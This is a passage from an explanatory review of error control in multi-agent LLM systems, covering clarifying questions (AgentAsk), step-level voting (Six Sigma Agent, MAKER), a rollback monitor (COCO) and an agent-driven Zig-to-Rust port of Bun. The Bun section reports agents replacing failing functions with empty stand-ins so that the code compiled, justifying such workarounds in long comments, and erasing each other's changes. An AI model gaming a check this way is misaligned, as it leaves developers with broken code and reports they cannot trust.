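Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini. This raised average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The 4.69-point gain reported in the abstract came from using GPT-5 instead of AgentAsk. In one system, AgentAsk raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.3% to 94.9%, while adding 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost. GPT-5 reached 95.1% but added 29% to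 the running time and 34% to the cost.

Better handoffs may not explain all of the gain. MMLU scores rose by more than five points when GPT-5 generated the questions, even though MMLU's multiple-choice questions contain few details that a handoff could lose. A question from a stronger model can also work as a hint. Separating the two effects would have required a version of the experiment in which the same model provided general advice instead of questions about the message.

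The rates in the last column of the table count an error as settled if AgentAsk didn't need to ask again, so they don't show whether the reply was correct. The training reward has the same weakness, since a needless question about a sound message would also earn the point if AgentAsk didn't need to ask again.

AgentAsk would probably ask about a fuel column with no unit. It would have less reason to ask about a column wrongly labelled "litres", because the column looks complete. Even if it did, the researcher would have to reopen the council's page to give a better answer than "litres". Lin and colleagues acknowledge that questions can't remove errors caused by an agent's own hallucinations.

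### Votes on small steps

A vote among several agents can remove occasional slips even when no one knows which agent made them. *The Six Sigma Agent*, by Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the software company Lyzr, describes a system that splits a job into small actions, each with one right answer. Several models carry out each action separately, producing five answers in total. A program groups answers with the same meaning, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000". If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the answer in that group that it judges most correct and complete. Otherwise the system adds four voters at a time, up to 13.

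Suppose each voter is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that wrong voters all give the same wrong answer. The vote then fails only if at least three of the five are wrong:

P(failure) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three voters out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The error rate falls from 5% to about 0.12%, and the chance of completing twenty steps without an error rises from 36% to about 98%.

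Voters that make the same mistakes gain much less. Patel and colleagues model this by supposing that all the voters share the same fate in a fraction *ρ* of cases and err independently in the rest:

P(failure) = (1 − ρ) × P(failure if independent) + ρ × 0.05

They report correlations of 0.42 for one model, 0.18 for one model with more randomness in its answers, and 0.08 for models from different families. Putting these values into their formula gives the following error rates.

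| Correlation between voters | Error rate with 5 voters | Error rate with 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Using different models therefore helps much more than adding voters. With 13 voters, the formula used by Patel and colleagues meets the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing, no more than 3.4 errors per million actions, only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. They conclude that their system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard, which seems to be a slip in the algebra.

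Patel and colleagues also report exactly 3.4 errors per million in three business applications. According to their appendix, these figures come from the binomial formula, not from counting observed errors. But the formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 voters. Showing by counting that the rate is below 3.4 per million would take roughly 880,000 independent actions without an error.

The rule for adding voters also has a gap. If three of five voters choose the same wrong answer, they make up 60%, so the system would accept it without adding more voters. Some of the paper's examples do add voters after a 3–2 split, which contradicts the stated rule.

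Patel and colleagues report that five parallel runs take 47% longer than one, because the system has to wait for the slowest, but that the system costs 80% less than an expensive reasoning model, because the voters are cheap models. They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the voters share. If five analysts receive the fuel column wrongly labelled "litres", they will all calculate the same wrong saving and vote for it unanimously.

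### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents the best demonstration of voting on small steps, a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

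MAKER gives each agent a single move to make. The agent receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree, the step comes out right with probability

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

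In the experiment, short answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, were wrong about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

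Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. But even at three votes per step, this puzzle takes more than three million model calls.

The steps have to be small. If each agent made many moves at once, two agents would rarely produce exactly the same sequence, and the number of attempts needed to get enough matching answers would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

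MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format instead of repairing them. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Such answers are rare, so discarding them hardly changes the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some steps remained unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

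MAKER is strong evidence against the claim that a chain of a million model calls must fail. But every agent had the correct strategy and an exact description of the position, so no agent had to discover a rule or interpret a source. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution rather than insight, and they name planning as a problem for later work. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the voters would presumably all have followed it.

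*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why MAKER works, which is that splitting up the task and checking each part keeps errors near zero even in a very deep chain. The theory fits MAKER only loosely, because it assumes deterministic checks while MAKER takes random samples. It also covers claims that go missing but not confidently wrong ones, so it would apply to a fuel column with no unit but not to one with the wrong unit.

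### Going back to an earlier point

Voting adds computation to every step, including those that would have gone right without it. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a monitor that checks selected agents' outputs while the other agents keep working.

1. COCO saves the state of the workflow and the instructions before a monitored agent starts.
2. A monitoring model reads the agent's output and looks for errors in logic, format and content.
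3. If it is confident enough that it has found an error, COCO returns to the saved state.
4. The agent tries again with a diagnosis of the error, instructions for fixing it, and its failed output as an example of what to avoid.
5. The later agents continue from the new output.

COCO allows one such correction per output, so the monitor and the agent can't go back and forth indefinitely. The monitor also runs on a different kind of model from the agent, to reduce the chance that both miss the same error.

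Liang and colleagues tested COCO on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and sentence writing. They report that it improved small models' performance by an average of 6.5%, bringing them to 95.1% of the performance of a model about 30 times larger and closing 53.9% of the gap. The 6.5% is probably a relative gain rather than percentage points, because the other two figures imply that the small models started at about 89% of the larger model's score.

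The paper describes COCO's overhead as constant however long the workflow is. This may be true of the delay when nothing goes wrong, but each monitored agent still needs a monitoring call, and an alarm means discarding whatever later agents have done in the meantime. Restoring the saved state also can't undo some actions, such as emailing the bus report to councillors.

Showing the agent its failed output may also make its next attempt worse. Cheng and colleagues found that models solved fewer problems after reading a wrong draft, even when told it was wrong. COCO adds a diagnosis, which may help, but a useful comparison would be a retry that shows the agent only the diagnosis.

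The monitor checks an output against the instructions and the recorded context. If the researcher wrongly recorded "litres", the analyst's work will look consistent with that record, and the monitor will have no reason to roll back. Claim tracing has the same problem when its reference material is wrong.

### A test suite and half a million lines of code

Software offers a stronger outside check, because a developer can run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest example here. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner, who created Bun, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He mainly wanted to prevent memory-handling mistakes, many of which Rust's compiler rejects.

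This is one developer's account of his own project. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), another developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's statement that the new version of Bun is in wide use, but it doesn't show how good that version is.

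Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and wrote the result up as a guide. Another workflow worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

In a typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks a model is biased toward accepting code it has just written.

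These reviewers had the kind of instruction that can make a model reject sound work. Sumner doesn't report how many of their objections were mistaken, but the code still had to compile and pass the tests after any unnecessary change, which limited the damage from false alarms. The reviewers also found real errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

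None of the first complete translation worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They then used Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on some systems. Because the tests were written in TypeScript, they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Tests failed in 972 files on the first full run and in 23 files two days later. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He says the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

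At list prices, the model calls before the merge would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

### Errors that passed the tests

Users and developers later found 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a statement that something must be true), but the Rust command the agents chose removes that code from the version users receive. One such assertion contained a step needed to update web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but broke in some cases for users.

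Another fault resembles an upstream assumption error. An agent used 64 as a placeholder for a larger value that the original code had calculated, and left a comment saying that a later phase would replace it, but none did. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

A test suite also can't show that the original behaviour was right. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, although the team had been running its tests on that version. After the merge, the team added security reviews and continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The fuzzing ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 further fixes.

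Some problems came from instructions rather than code. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepts an empty function, so this met the request without fixing the errors. Sumner noticed that agents wrote long comments to justify such workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. In another early run, agents sharing a copy of the code used commands that hid or erased each other's changes, so he banned those commands.

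### Must long chains fail?

The Bun port contradicts the strong claim that errors must overwhelm long chains. The agents recorded 6,502 changes. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody could repair a mistake, the chance of getting all of them right would be pⁿ, or about 0.15%. That formula doesn't apply because the agents made thousands of mistakes and then fixed them.

MAKER and the Bun port avoided the failure predicted by the formula in different ways. MAKER voted on each move before starting the next, because one wrong move would have spoiled everything after it. For the Bun port, Sumner let agents write a complete translation full of errors, then used the compiler and the tests to find them. His approach tolerates a much higher error rate, as long as something outside the agents can identify the errors and the agents can still fix them.

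The project had advantages that most multi-agent work lacks. The old program defined what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and an engineer who knew the code watched the runs and changed the process when it went wrong. The council has no earlier report with the correct fuel saving to check its own figure against. A developer could still write useful tests, such as one that opens the source page and compares its unit with the unit in the table. But someone has to think of that test first, just as someone has to name a hazard before an agent will reliably look for it.

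### One agent instead of several

Developers can also avoid handoff errors by having fewer handoffs. If one agent both read the council's page and calculated the saving, the heading "US gallons" would still be in its context when it did the sums.

In AgentAsk's published results, GPT-4o mini averaged 75.9% on the five tests when it answered alone with written working, compared with 78.5–80.0% for the multi-agent systems before AgentAsk was added. Some of the difference may come from the multi-agent systems' extra computation, because the budgets weren't equal. A fairer baseline would give the single model the same budget for longer working or for several attempts and a vote.

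In Bertalanič and Fortuna's 2026 tests, one agent with a longer answer limit did at least as well as the debating team. The tests used small models answering test questions, so the result may not carry over to long jobs with tools. The comparison of team structures by Kim, Gu and colleagues suggests using teams only for tasks that divide into separate parts.

A single agent's context fills up with its earlier work, including its mistakes, and no other agent looks at the sources. Sumner's separation of writers and reviewers suggests a compromise for the bus report. One agent could research, calculate and write, and a second could receive only the finished report and the council's page, with instructions to compare the figures and their units.
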